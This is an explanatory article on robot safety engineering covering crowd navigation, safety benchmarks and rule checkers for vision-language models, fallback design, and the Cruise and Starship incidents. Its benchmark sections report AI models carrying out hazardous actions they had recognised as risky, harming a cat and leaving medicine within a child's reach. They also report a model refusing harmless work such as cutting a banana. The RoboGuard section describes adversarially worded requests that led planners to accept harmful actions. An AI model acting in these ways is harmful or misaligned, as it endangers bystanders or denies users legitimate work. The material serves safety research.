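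The replacement planner calculates how much energy it would take to tip the vehicle over. On level ground, tipping it would mean raising its centre of mass by about 26 cm. The planner penalises any movement that brings the required energy close to zero, using a model that includes the suspension and the ground under each wheel. In 9,900 simulated trials at 5 to 10 m/s, the new planner had the higher success rate in 52% of the comparisons and the lower one in 8%. In 48 runs with the real vehicle at up to 5.5 m/s, the old planner failed once in 24 attempts and the new one never failed. That failure was a slide towards some trees, so the real runs provide almost no evidence about rollovers. The vehicle also had an accurate map in advance, which a robot in an unfamiliar place would not have.

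### The robot that freezes in a crowd

Every method so far makes the robot more careful by ruling out or discouraging some of its options, and in a crowd it may have none left. Suppose the standard deviation of a pedestrian's predicted position grows by 0.5 m for each second of prediction. After four seconds it is 2 m, and a 1% chance constraint puts a margin of 4.7 m on either side of the person, which is wider than most pavements. The planner finds no safe path, and the robot stands still until the crowd has gone.

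*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains why better prediction isn't enough to keep a robot from freezing in a crowd. When two people walk side by side towards the robot, with no gap between them and the walls, a perfect forecast of where they would walk if the robot weren't there shows the way as blocked. In reality, one of them will probably step behind the other to let the robot pass, as people routinely do for each other. *Frozone* (2020) reports that the earliest work on the problem also concluded that the planner has to model how people and robots make room for each other.

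It is dangerous for a planner to assume that people will step aside, because someone looking at a phone may not, and a blind person may not know that the robot is there. A sensible compromise is to let the planner assume cooperation when it chooses a route, but not when it checks whether the robot can still stop. The robot could then drive slowly towards a gap that is likely to open, and still stop in time if the gap stayed closed.

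Other remedies change when the robot acts or how far it plans:

- *Look Further* (2026) describes a robot for residential buildings that starts to make way when a person is still 8 m away. Its developers tested it in a study with real people. At the invented robot's top speed, it and a person walking towards it would cover 8 m in 2.6 seconds, so it would have to start earlier or drive more slowly.
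- *Optimal-Horizon Social Robot Navigation in Heterogeneous Crowds* (2026) adjusts how far ahead the robot plans. A shorter plan leaves out the vaguest predictions, which are the ones that block every path, but the robot then has less warning of trouble. The paper reports fewer collisions and shorter journeys than with competing methods.
- *Target Reaching Behaviour for Unfreezing the Robot* (2020) treats people who block the way as people the robot can interact with, instead of as obstacles. For a delivery robot, this could be as simple as a recorded "excuse me".

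It is hard to say which method works best. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) points out that many demonstrations in dense crowds don't report crowd density or test the robot in denser crowds than its developers used. A robot that copes with a weekday shopping street might still freeze in the crowd leaving a stadium.

Freezing is not always safe, because the robot may be halfway across a road. Before it starts to cross, it must therefore check that it can reach the far pavement in time, accounting for people standing where it would need to go.

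## Robots directed by language and vision models

A planner that compares distances and penalties can guide a robot to the kitchen, but it cannot interpret an instruction like "clear the table." Developers use large models for that, like those that run chatbots, trained on text, images and often recordings of robots.

### From an instruction to a movement

A vision-language model (VLM) takes in text and images and produces text, which can be a plan. A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction directly into motor commands. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind uses both. The VLM observes the room, works out the steps of a task, passes each step to the VLA and tracks progress until the task is done.

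Robots failed less often on long tasks when a model trained for robotics did the planning, mostly because it made fewer planning errors. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) compares this model with a general-purpose one. With the general-purpose model, the total failure rate was 44.5%, and wrong plans or instructions accounted for 25.5 percentage points of that. With the robotics model, the total was 22%, and planning errors accounted for 9 points.

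Other software can check a plan in words before the robot moves, but a VLA is harder to check. The decision analysis from York requires engineers to know what the robot's belief state contains, and a VLA may have no separate place where they can look it up. Li and colleagues note that such end-to-end designs are harder to interpret and therefore need more testing after development.

Both kinds of model make mistakes, and these add up because a robot makes so many movements. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) calculate in *What “Safe Robot” Means* that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day would make 100 mistakes a day. Most would be harmless, such as dropping a sock. But if 1 mistake in 1,000 injured someone, the robot would cause an injury every ten days. To cut that to one injury in ten years, it would have to act as intended about 99.997% of the time,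 making only one mistake in about 36,500 movements.

### Hazards of meaning

Suppose a household robot puts a plastic bowl on a lit hob. Its arm moves at 0.1 m/s, nobody is within 3 m, and the gripper presses only on the bowl. The robot has stayed within every limit on distance, speed and force, but the kitchen may still catch fire. The same movement would be harmless if the hob were off.

The hypothetical delivery robot could cause a similar accident when delivering a prescription. If it stopped a metre from the door and opened its lid, a child could take out someone else's pills, and a force gauge would not detect the danger.

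The danger in both cases depends on what the objects are, what state they are in and who is nearby. Researchers call this part of the problem "semantic safety". In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) add the examples of serving peanuts to someone with an allergy and pointing a knife at a person. They argue that nobody could list all such dangers. A model trained on a huge amount of text and images might recognise many of them without a list, so it makes sense to test how well it does so.

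### Robot constitutions and the ASIMOV tests

Sermanet and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, built a set of tests called ASIMOV and used the same process to write safety rules. For the part that uses images, it works like this:

1. Take an ordinary picture from a camera on a robot or a person in a home or office.
2. Have a VLM propose a dangerous change, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and have an image generator make it.
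3. Have the VLM invent several contexts for the picture, with good, neutral and bad instructions for each. Picking up a chainsaw may be right for a demolition robot and wrong for a robot butler.
4. Have the VLM write a rule against each bad outcome, such as "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".
5. Have people vote on which instructions are undesirable, to supply the correct answers.

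Another part of the tests starts from injury reports by American hospitals.

A "constitution" is a list of rules that developers put in the model's prompt. To keep the list short, software adds a rule only if the list doesn't already cover it and it doesn't conflict with the existing rules. A model then looks for situations where a rule gives a bad result, and amends it. For example, Isaac Asimov's fictional first law, that a robot may not injure a human being, would forbid surgery, so the amended version requires the robot to minimise harm.

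The researchers measured how often the model's verdict on an instruction agreed with the human one. They repeated the test with a prompt that told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, to see whether the written rules would still hold if the model's own values were wrong. These are some of the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro:

| Constitution | Length in characters | Agreement, normal | Agreement, values reversed |
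|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Two lines about a "good person", amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The best score Sermanet and colleagues report, 84.3%, is the average of the two figures in the bottom row. The corresponding average without a constitution is 58.6%. The difference between these averages overstates the benefit in normal use, where the long constitution raised agreement by only about 4 points and two lines of text did slightly better. The long constitution mainly protects against a model whose values have gone wrong. That protection may be worth having, but 300,000 characters is the length of a short novel, and few people would review it properly.

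The score also gives every error the same weight. In a live trial, the model correctly rejected using a knife on a hand, but it also rejected cutting a banana, because the rules protected fragile items. A safety case needs separate figures for rejecting harmless actions, which is annoying, and for allowing harmful ones, which is dangerous.

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, a harder version of the ASIMOV benchmark. One of its 319 written scenarios is based on a report of a three-year-old with a pill from the grandmother's pill case. The model has to name the most likely injury, rate its severity and predict what would happen if the robot warned the grandmother. The leading models of September 2025 named the type of injury correctly 92.3% of the time on average. They were much worse at predicting the effect of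 an action, with a best score of 74%.

The models also struggled to apply a robot's physical limits to a picture. For example, a model told that a robot could lift 10 kg with each arm had to point only to objects that the robot could safely lift. Even the best of the standard models broke the stated limits in 38.6% of cases. Jindal and colleagues trained a robotics model on just 200 examples that listed each object and marked whether it met the limit before giving an answer. When they also penalized the model for pointing at forbidden objects, it broke the limits less often than any other model.

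Newer models score much higher for safety. According to Google's figures, reproduced in *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026), the planner released in July 2026 scored 97.9% for following safety instructions, up from 47.2% for the April version, and 93.0% for detecting people within 1 m, up from 51.1%. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the planner stopped a humanoid robot when someone came near and resumed work once the area was clear.

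This is fast progress, but 93.0% is still low for a safety function. If someone came within a metre of the robot 50 times a day, the same error rate would mean three or four errors a day. The figure doesn't separate missed people from needless stops. Google has also introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, a test that, according to Parada, measures whether a planner refuses unsafe actions, whether it predicts if a task is possible, and whether it asks for help when unsure. Utomo notes that the launch announcement gives no scores for it.

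### Recognising a danger and then causing it

Most of these tests consist of questions, and a model that answers correctly may still act dangerously. Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Look Before You Jump In*, using 91 dangerous household scenes in a simulator. In one scene, a cat is in the way of a microwave door that the robot is told to close. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered yes when asked whether this was risky. But when it controlled the robot arm, it planned to keep clear of the cat, then closed the door and hit the cat.

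Ten of the twelve vision-language models recognised more than 87% of the dangerous instructions as risky, but only two refused to carry them out in more than 70% of runs. In about half of the runs that ended in harm, the model never mentioned the victim or the hazard. The models did particularly badly in poisoning scenes, such as one where the robot puts medicine within a child's reach, and 61.1% of those runs ended in a hazardous state.

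The prompt in these tests didn't mention safety, and the researchers set the models to reason only briefly, so a product with a good constitution might do better. The researchers also reworded the instructions, in some cases to hide the danger. The results are still strong evidence that a high score on questions can't replace a test of what the robot does.

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) caused little harm, but only because they could rarely complete the tasks. They learn by imitating demonstrations, which don't teach them to decline a task. After Chang and colleagues trained some VLAs on similar tasks without hazards, those models completed more of the safe tasks but also did more harm. Training that only improves a VLA's ability to complete tasks may therefore make it more dangerous.

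Refusing everything isn't a solution either, because a kitchen assistant sometimes has to pass a knife. *LEASH* (2026) describes tests on a real robot arm in which four leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, had to move a cleaver around a person's hand or pass someone a small knife. The models were more cautious around real people than in simulation, but none completed either task safely.

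### Training under a cost limit

Instead of writing rules in the prompt, developers can change the model itself by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many actions and training strengthens those that earn a high reward. SafeVLA, a method for training VLAs, adds a limit on harm. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes the problem it solves. With π for the model's way of choosing actions, r for the reward and c for the costs, it is:

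maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(t)] over π, subject to E[Σ γᵗ cⱼ(t)] ≤ dⱼ for each type of cost j

E means the average over many runs, and the discount factor γ makes later rewards and costs count slightly less. Each dⱼ is a limit, such as the number of collisions allowed per run.

A common way to solve such a problem is to multiply the cost by a weight λ and subtract the result from the reward. Training raises λ when the cost is over budget and lowers it when the cost is under. Suppose a robot can clear a table quickly, for a reward of 10 and an average of 0.5 collisions per run, or carefully, for a reward of 8 and an average of 0.1 collisions. The budget is 0.2. At λ = 2, the quick way scores 10 − 1 = 9 and the careful way 7.8, so the robot learns the quick way and exceeds the budget. At λ = 6, the quick way scores 7 and the careful way 7.4, so the robot learns the careful way. The two score the same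 at λ = 5, and the best solution within the budget is to use the quick way in a quarter of the runs, which gives an average of 0.2 collisions.

A robot trained under a budget can still take the dangerous action a quarter of the time, because the budget limits the average and doesn't rule out any particular collision. *ShieldVLA* (2026) criticises current methods on similar grounds, and adds that they can make robots too cautious.

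SafeVLA's developers also look for failures to train the model on. They define unsafe events, create situations that provoke them, assign penalties and then test the model in many scenarios. *Pure Vision Language Action (VLA) Models* (2025) reports that the method significantly reduced risky events in tests of navigation and object handling, particularly when instructions were ambiguous.

ShieldVLA reports better results than SafeVLA with a different approach, based on the idea behind reachability analysis. It learns to estimate from camera images whether the robot is still in a state where it can stay safe. In safe states, training rewards progress on the task. Near the edge of the safe states, it rewards only getting back to safety. Across five benchmarks, this reduced the total safety cost by 57% on average and raised the task success rate by 0.13 compared with SafeVLA. The safety estimate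 is learned using another model's scores of the images, so it doesn't carry the guarantee of an exact reachability calculation.

Safety training penalizes only the harms that someone has chosen to count. *SafeDojo* (2026) describes training inside a learned video model that predicts collisions, so a real robot doesn't have to cause them. But a robot trained only to avoid collisions could melt a plastic bowl on the hob every time without penalty, because the bowl doesn't collide with anything.

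Success rates don't reveal whether a robot acts safely. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports results from a separate test, SafeVLA-Bench, which checks simulated runs against safety rules. Models that completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks were unsafe in 18% to 28% of runs.

### Checking a plan against the scene

A third option is to leave the planner unchanged and check its plans. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023) used temporal logic, a notation for rules about what must always or eventually be true, to check plans written by a language model. But someone had to specify the constraints, and a rule that mentions a particular hob is no use in a house the robot has never seen.

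*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker called RoboGuard that writes the specific rules itself. Before the robot starts work, a designer supplies general rules, such as not harming anyone, and a list of the robot's possible actions. The robot then builds a map of the objects and places around it. A second language model, which never receives the user's instructions, uses the map to turn the general rules into temporal logic for that scene.

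In the kitchen, the general rule might be "Do not put anything that can melt on a hot surface". If the map contains a plastic bowl, a steel pan and a lit hob, the second model should write:

G ¬place(bowl, hob)

Given the rule "never place the bowl on the hob", ordinary software with no learned parts checks the robot's proposed plan step by step. It accepts "pick up the pan, place the pan on the hob" but rejects the same plan with the bowl. When it rejects a plan, it substitutes one that satisfies the rules. The rules change with the robot's map, so in one trial, a rule against driving into a person appeared only once the robot had found a person.

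People can also deliberately word requests to make such a robot do harm, and Ravichandran and colleagues used such requests as their worst case. In simulation, the planner accepted 92.3% of them without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. For plain harmful requests, the rate fell from 1.3% to 0.2%. On a real wheeled robot, none of 35 dangerous requests succeeded and all ten safe tasks still worked. That is encouraging, but with only 35 requests, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 8%.

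Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the final plan always satisfies the temporal logic rules, but not that the rules are right. If the model that writes the rules doesn't recognise that the bowl is plastic, or the map wrongly lists the hob as off, no rule will forbid the plan and the checker will approve it. Most of the difficulty has moved from the planner to the model that writes the rules. When the researchers stopped that model from reasoning step by step, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. In their example, the model had to recognise that a hammer could be a weapon as well as a tool.

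Blocking a plan can also leave a hazard in place. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) argues that such checkers struggle when a harmless task becomes dangerous partway through. For example, a robot might boil some water and then plan to leave the kitchen with the hob still on. Stopping the robot would not turn off the hob, so the rules need to require missing safety actions as well as forbid dangerous ones.

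LEASH, from November 2026, adds checks at several stages, using one safety policy and three "gates". Two of the gates can reject an operation but can't end the task, because LEASH's developers don't think current models reason well enough to decide when to end it.

### Can a learned judgement carry a safety claim?

Jindal and colleagues hope that closing the gaps they found will allow AI systems to meet the standards that grade the reliability of safety functions. On this view, a learned model could eventually support a safety claim like any other component if it performed well enough. A serious argument for this view is that a learned model is the only part of the robot that might be able to tell a sweet from a pill, which a laser scanner can't do.

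*VLSA* (2025) takes the opposite position, arguing that VLAs need a separate layer that enforces explicit physical limits while the robot runs. Its reasoning is that training makes safe behaviour more likely, but the robot still depends on a model with probabilistic output. Google's practice is closer to this position. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* describes a layered approach in which the model can trigger lower-level collision-avoidance systems. *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind's documentation for the July planner, tells users not to use the company's robotics models for safety-critical work, including work where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone.

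Current test results are too weak to settle the question in favour of learned judgement. Even a perfect score on the 319 written scenarios in ASIMOV-2.0 would only show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate on similar scenarios was below about 1%. At 10,000 movements a day, a 1% error rate would mean 100 mistakes a day.

For distance, speed and force, then, I see no good reason to do without an independent layer.

 

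*How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, a 2026 benchmark for humanoids working with people, combines numerical rules for the language model with a separate monitor that checks whether the robot complies. For example, the robot must slow to 30% of its top speed when a person is within 1 m. It must also stop if the camera disconnects.

The independent safety layer has to extend to the motors, which is difficult on a legged robot. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* describes a humanoid that moves small cubes between two workstations. A light curtain guards the open side of its work area, and a safety-rated controller sends the robot a stop message instead of cutting its power. The robot's own software then has to stop the robot without letting it fall.

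Hazards that depend on understanding a situation are harder to guard against, but a maker can sometimes reduce them to something a simple device can measure. A household robot could carry a thermal camera and refuse to put anything except a listed metal pan on a surface above 60 °C. The delivery robot could keep medicine in a locked compartment that opens only with the customer's code, so no model has to judge who is at the door. Limiting the force a robot can apply would make a microwave door less dangerous to a cat that the model had overlooked.

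In other cases, such as noticing that a sauce contains peanuts, the robot may have only a model's learned judgement to rely on. A second model could check the first, but two models trained on similar data will probably make some of the same mistakes, just as a planner and a monitor do when they use the same camera. A maker who can't show a low enough error rate for such a task should not allow the robot to do it.

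## What the robot does outside the conditions it was designed for

A company can keep its robots away from streets and tasks it hasn't shown to be safe, but it can't stop an approved street from changing. A water main may burst, or roadworks may force everyone off the pavement into the road. The robot is then outside its operating domain, where the evidence for its safety no longer applies. Stage 7 of SACE covers this situation. The team analyses what could happen outside the domain, makes sure the robot can recognise the boundary, checks how control passes between robot and human there, and chooses a strategy that keeps the risk as low as possible.

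Hawkins and colleagues list six ways a robot can end up operating by itself outside its domain. The surroundings may change without warning, as when a flash flood covers a road. The robot may fail to recognise the boundary, or recognise it too late. The boundary may be unclear. For example, a farm robot allowed to work in rain but not in snow has no definite limit to apply as rain turns to sleet. The robot may also recognise the boundary but find nobody to take over, or take too long to hand over control.

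If nobody can take over, continuing to operate may be the safest option, so the team has to analyse the robot's decisions outside the domain too. The team starts by listing what would be different there. Suppose the invented delivery robot's domain excludes ice, where it can brake at only 0.2 m/s² instead of 1.0 m/s². From top speed it would need 0.75 + 1.5² ÷ (2 × 0.2) = 6.4 m to stop, further than its sensors reach.

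### Recognising the boundary

A robot often can't directly measure whether it has reached the limit of its domain. In one of SACE's examples, a car has no instrument to measure rainfall, so it uses the setting of its automatic wipers to judge whether the rain is within its domain's limit. This is acceptable because the wipers switch to their fast setting before the rain reaches the limit. The invented robot could use an air temperature below 3 °C as a proxy for ice. But it would stay indoors on many dry winter days, and it could still encounter ice in a shaded alley at 5 °C.

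Sensors are noisy and slow, so the robot needs a safety margin. Hawkins and colleagues describe a drone that can fly safely in winds below 15 km/h with gusts of up to 20 km/h, but uses a simpler limit of 12 km/h. If the wind hovers around 12 km/h, the drone could keep switching between its modes for inside and outside its design conditions. To prevent this, it could stay in the "outside" mode for a minimum time each time the wind crosses the limit.

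Responding to a boundary too early can also be dangerous. If the delivery robot is halfway across a road when its thermometer reading drops to 2.9 °C, it should finish crossing before it responds.

### Checking the design's assumptions

A robot can also check during operation whether the assumptions behind its design still hold. Aniculaesei, Howar and colleagues tried this with a simulated service robot in *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (2016). At design time, they used a model checker to verify that the robot would always stop before an oncoming obstacle reached it, assuming that the obstacle never exceeded 0.2 m/s. During the simulation, a monitor checked the obstacle's actual speed and made the robot brake if the speed exceeded this limit.

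The robot avoided some obstacles that moved faster than it was designed to handle, but it hit the fastest ones. It also hit obstacles moving slower than 0.2 m/s when the area it reacted within was too small. The tests used only one moving obstacle, which approached the robot head-on, so they show that the idea can work but not how well it would work on a busy street.

The invented robot similarly assumes that people walk at no more than 1.6 m/s. Suppose it detects someone 6 m away running towards it at 10 km/h. Even if it starts its emergency stop at once, it will still be moving at about 0.5 m/s when the runner reaches it, unless the runner swerves. The check comes too late to prevent this collision, but it makes the impact much milder. If the robot then stays just below 1.2 m/s for the rest of the street, it can stop before another such runner detected 6 m away reaches it, not counting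 sensor margins.

The robot could check its brakes by braking briefly on an empty stretch of pavement and measuring how quickly it slows. This would detect ice far more reliably than a thermometer, at least on the patch it tested. But such checks work only for assumptions that somebody wrote down and the robot can test.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Software can also look for inputs unlike the data used to train the robot's recognition software, such as a Chinese traffic sign in front of a car designed for Europe. It does not need a list of what might be wrong. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews ways to do this. Many detectors calculate how far an input is from the training data and raise an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold.

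A low threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but raises more false alarms. Suppose the 1,000 invented robots make 27,000 crossings a day, and 1 crossing in 1,000 is unlike anything in the training data. Familiar crossings have an average score of 0 and unfamiliar ones an average of 3, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The results would be:

| Threshold | Unfamiliar crossings missed | Missed per day | False alarms per day |
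|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 0.6 | 4,280 |
| 2 | 16% | 4.3 | 614 |
| 3 | 50% | 13.5 | 36 |

If a remote operator spent one minute on each false alarm, the false alarms would take about 10 hours of work a day at a threshold of 2 and about 71 hours at a threshold of 1. Catching 99% of the unfamiliar crossings would raise false alarms at a quarter of the ordinary ones. Hodge and colleagues therefore want requirements to specify both a false alarm rate and a detection rate, instead of a "robust" detector.

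The best alarm threshold depends on what the robot does after an alarm. The company can tolerate many false alarms if the robot only slows down a little on the pavement, but not if the robot calls an operator.

The table is also optimistic, because it assumes that unfamiliar crossings look very different from familiar ones. If unfamiliar crossings had an average score of 1 instead of 3, a threshold of 2 would miss 84% of them. Hodge and colleagues identify cases that differ only slightly from familiar ones as an open problem. The light that apparently misled the robot in Tallinn may have been such a case.

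Hodge and colleagues also warn against treating the detector's accuracy as a measure of the robot's safety, because unfamiliar inputs are often harmless. The team still has to find out how often a missed alarm leads to a dangerous decision.

### Handing over control

A robot is either inside or outside its domain, and either the software or a person is in control. SACE calls for the team to check every possible change between these four states. Some changes are routine, such as the software resuming control inside the domain, but others should never happen. Suppose an operator is steering the invented robot along a road to get past roadworks, and the radio link fails. The robot must not resume its delivery by itself, because it is still outside its domain. It needs a fallback that works without the operator.

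Handovers can go wrong even when the link works. Hawkins and colleagues cite evidence that a driver who takes over from an autonomous car may need about 35 seconds to steer steadily. A remote operator may need as long, since they have to work out where the robot is and what is around it. The robot can usually wait that long at the kerb, but not on a 10 m crossing, which normally takes it 6.7 seconds.

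Operators who rarely take over also lose skill, and then have to take over in the most difficult situations. They may override a robot that is behaving safely. For example, an operator might see the robot waiting at a green signal and order it to go without noticing the car it had detected. Preventing operators from overriding the robot when it detects a vehicle would avoid this error, but it would also leave the robot stuck whenever the detection was false.

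### Why stopping isn't always safe

Stopping is usually safe on a wide pavement but not in the middle of a road. The possible fallbacks differ in how long they take and what they depend on:

| Fallback | Time needed by the invented robot | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 2 s from top speed | It may block a road or an exit |
| Slow to 0.5 m/s | 1.5 s from top speed | It takes longer to leave a dangerous place |
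| Retreat | 7.3 s from the middle of a 10 m road | Someone may be behind it |
| Ask a remote operator | Perhaps 35 s | The link may fail, or the danger may not wait |

The retreat time assumes that the robot stops, then reverses at up to 1.5 m/s, accelerating at 1.0 m/s². Continuing to the far side from the middle of the road would take only 3.3 seconds. Once the robot is more than 2 m into the road, it gets off the road sooner by continuing than by reversing, so a sensible rule is to keep going from that point unless something is in the way.

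Slowing down works best when the robot knows where problems are likely. After its delivery robots crashed into bus shelters, Serve Robotics updated their software so that they slow down near shelters, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*. The lower speed reduces the force of an impact even if the robot fails to detect the glass, but the update doesn't help with a new shelter that is missing from the map.

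Some machines can't simply stop. A drone has to land, but SACE gives the example of one that a storm has blown out to sea, where it would be lost if it landed. An underwater vehicle that sinks below its permitted depth should usually rise, but it must not surface under a boat. Each of these fallbacks needs its own hazard analysis.

A legged robot also has to stay upright while it stops. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the company added an external safety controller to its humanoid, Digit, early on, but the robot would fall if communication with the controller failed. Agility then put a safety controller inside the robot and added a "category 1" stop. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that this stop keeps the motors powered until the robot can come to rest without falling.

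When people come near, Agility's Digit 5, unveiled in September 2026, can also fall back on moving out of the way, standing still or lowering itself into a seated position, according to Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*. In a promotional video, it drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. Agility wants Digit 5 to share a space with workers at a safe distance, without the barriers its earlier humanoids worked behind.

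Kneeling reduces the energy a humanoid would release if it fell. If a 70 kg humanoid falls and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 m, it releases about 550 joules, 14 times the energy of the invented delivery robot at top speed. Halving the drop halves the energy. But the robot may not be stable while it is kneeling down. If kneeling takes 2 seconds, a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 3.2 m in that time, so the robot has to detect people at least that far beyond the distance at which it could fall on them. A video can show that the movement works, but not how often the robot fails to detect someone.

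### The Cruise robotaxi

Pulling over is a reasonable fallback after a breakdown but can be dangerous after a collision. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Order of Suspension* (2023), the taxi braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was still underneath, moving about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7 mph. The department found that this second movement increased the risk of further injury and may have caused it. It suspended Cruise's permit, partly because the company had not disclosed the movement at a meeting the day after the crash.

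According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the taxi pulled over because its software misclassified the crash as a side collision, and Cruise had chosen to have the taxi pull over after side collisions instead of staying put. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 to 100 million miles. It recalled the software on 950 vehicles and says the updated version would have kept the taxi stationary.

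*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the timing from investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. The taxi started moving again about a twentieth of a second after it stopped. Remote staff connected within 5 seconds of the impact, but by then the taxi was already pulling over. The investigators found no faulty hardware or software. The taxi had lost track of the pedestrian, and its software didn't recognise that she was trapped, even though a side camera showed her legs throughout.

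Pulling over is meant to prevent a second crash, and Koopman suggests that Cruise may also have wanted to avoid blocking traffic, which its taxis had been criticized for. Other drivers benefit from a clear road, but the person under the car bears the risk. Hawkins and colleagues similarly argue that the people who decide whether a fallback's risk is acceptable are often not the people exposed to it, so the engineers making that decision should record and communicate their reasons.

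Koopman concludes that a vehicle should not move after a collision until it is clear where every vulnerable road user is, including anyone underneath. A companion article, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), argues that waiting for remote confirmation would have prevented the dragging. This is convincing because the taxi could have waited without recognising the trapped pedestrian, as long as it registered that it had hit something that might be a person.

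### The Arizona lawsuit

A woman suing Starship in Arizona alleges that one of its delivery robots reversed into her in September 2023 as she walked behind it. She was 73 and says the fall fractured her spine, according to KYMA. The available reports don't mention a court ruling on her claims.

*Starship Robot Vs Ped Incident* (Van Buhler, 2023), a campus police report, describes security camera footage of a Starship robot hitting a pedestrian. According to the report, the robot had driven past her when it suddenly reversed and knocked her down. It then went forward a few feet and reversed towards her again while she was on the ground. The analyst who reviewed the footage wrote that it stopped before hitting her a second time.

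The footage doesn't show whether a person or the software made the robot reverse. Arizona law requires someone to monitor such robots and be able to take control, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* (2026). The lawsuit alleges that an unnamed remote operator either failed to intervene or steered the robot into her. If an operator steered it, a safety monitor that also checked the operator's commands might have prevented the injury, but a better planner would not have. In either case, a robot that may reverse needs to detect people behind it as reliably as people in front.

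### A post-contact requirement for the invented robot

When deciding what a robot should do after touching someone, its maker has to compare the risk of moving with the risk of staying still. Never moving after contact would be the simplest rule, but it could leave a person's leg pinned against a wall or the robot blocking a road.

Suppose that after 1 in 5 collisions with a person, the person is still against or under the robot, and that moving would then injure them half the time. Moving without checking for them would injure someone after 10% of collisions. If waiting in the road for an operator leads to a second accident that injures someone in 0.5% of cases, waiting is 20 times less likely to lead to a further injury. If the robot's sensors could check whether anyone was there, moving would be safer than waiting only if they missed fewer than 5% of trapped people.

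That may sound easy, but a person pressed against the robot may be hidden from its sensors, and the collision may have damaged them. Koopman notes that parts of the Cruise taxi blocked its own laser sensors' view of the pedestrian. Until the maker has tested detection under these conditions, waiting should be the default. For the invented robot, this gives five requirements:

1. When the robot touches a person or an object it can't identify, or loses track of a person within 1 m, it shall start braking within 0.5 s and stop pushing with its motors.
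2. While it is stopped after such an event, it shall not move in any direction until a remote operator has accounted for everyone who was nearby and confirmed that nobody is against or under it.
3. When such an event occurs, it shall alert an operator within 1 s and switch on its warning lights. The operator shall call the emergency services if anyone may be hurt.
4. If the link to the operator fails, then the robot shall stay where it is and display a telephone number.
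5. While it is stopped, a bystander shall be able to release its brakes by hand and push or lift it away.

The fifth requirement covers a pinned leg and a robot left in the road. It is practical because the robot weighs only 35 kg, and it would not work for a car. The first requirement includes losing track of someone nearby because a person who falls may disappear from the robot's belief state, as the pedestrian disappeared from the taxi's.

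A tester can check most of this with a dummy and a disconnected radio. The dummy should fall in front of, beside and behind the robot, and the robot should fail the test if it moves at all after stopping, even away from the dummy.

The first requirement will also cause false alarms, since a robot on a busy pavement brushes against coats and hedges. If each of the 1,000 robots did this five times a day, operators would answer 5,000 calls a day. The maker could let the robot carry on when the contact force is below a set level, but only if the robot can still detect the person standing upright afterwards.

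## Checking the robot's decisions against the goals

A tester with a dummy can check in an afternoon whether the hypothetical delivery robot stays still after a collision. Checking that it wrongly enters fewer than 1 in 100,000 crossings takes far longer. At 27 crossings a day, even a robot with ten times that error rate would make a wrong entry only about once a year.

In stage 8 of SACE, the team chooses testing (including simulation), formal verification or both. Formal verification means proving that a mathematical model of the robot always has a stated property. Hawkins and colleagues advise caution with formal methods for autonomous systems and want testing used alongside them.

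### Turning decisions into states

SMOF uses a model checker to test the rules of a safety monitor, and a model checker can also check the robot's own decisions. Many robots choose their actions with a behaviour tree, which the software runs from the top at every "tick", perhaps ten times a second. Some nodes check a condition and others start an action. A sequence node runs its children in order until one fails, and a selector node tries its children in order until one succeeds.

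At the kerb, the invented robot might use a selector with two children. The first is a sequence in which the robot checks that the belief state is green, checks that the road is clear, and then enters it. If either check fails, the selector moves to the second child, which makes the robot wait.

A state consists of the values of all the variables at one moment. If the signal can be red or green, the belief state can be red or green, and the robot can be at the kerb, in the road or on the far pavement, there are 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 states. The model checker starts from the permitted starting states and follows every possible tick until it finds no new states. If it finds a tick with an entry command while the belief state is red, it prints the steps that led there, called a counterexample. If it finds none, the rule holds for every possible run of the model, including runs that testers might not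 think to try.

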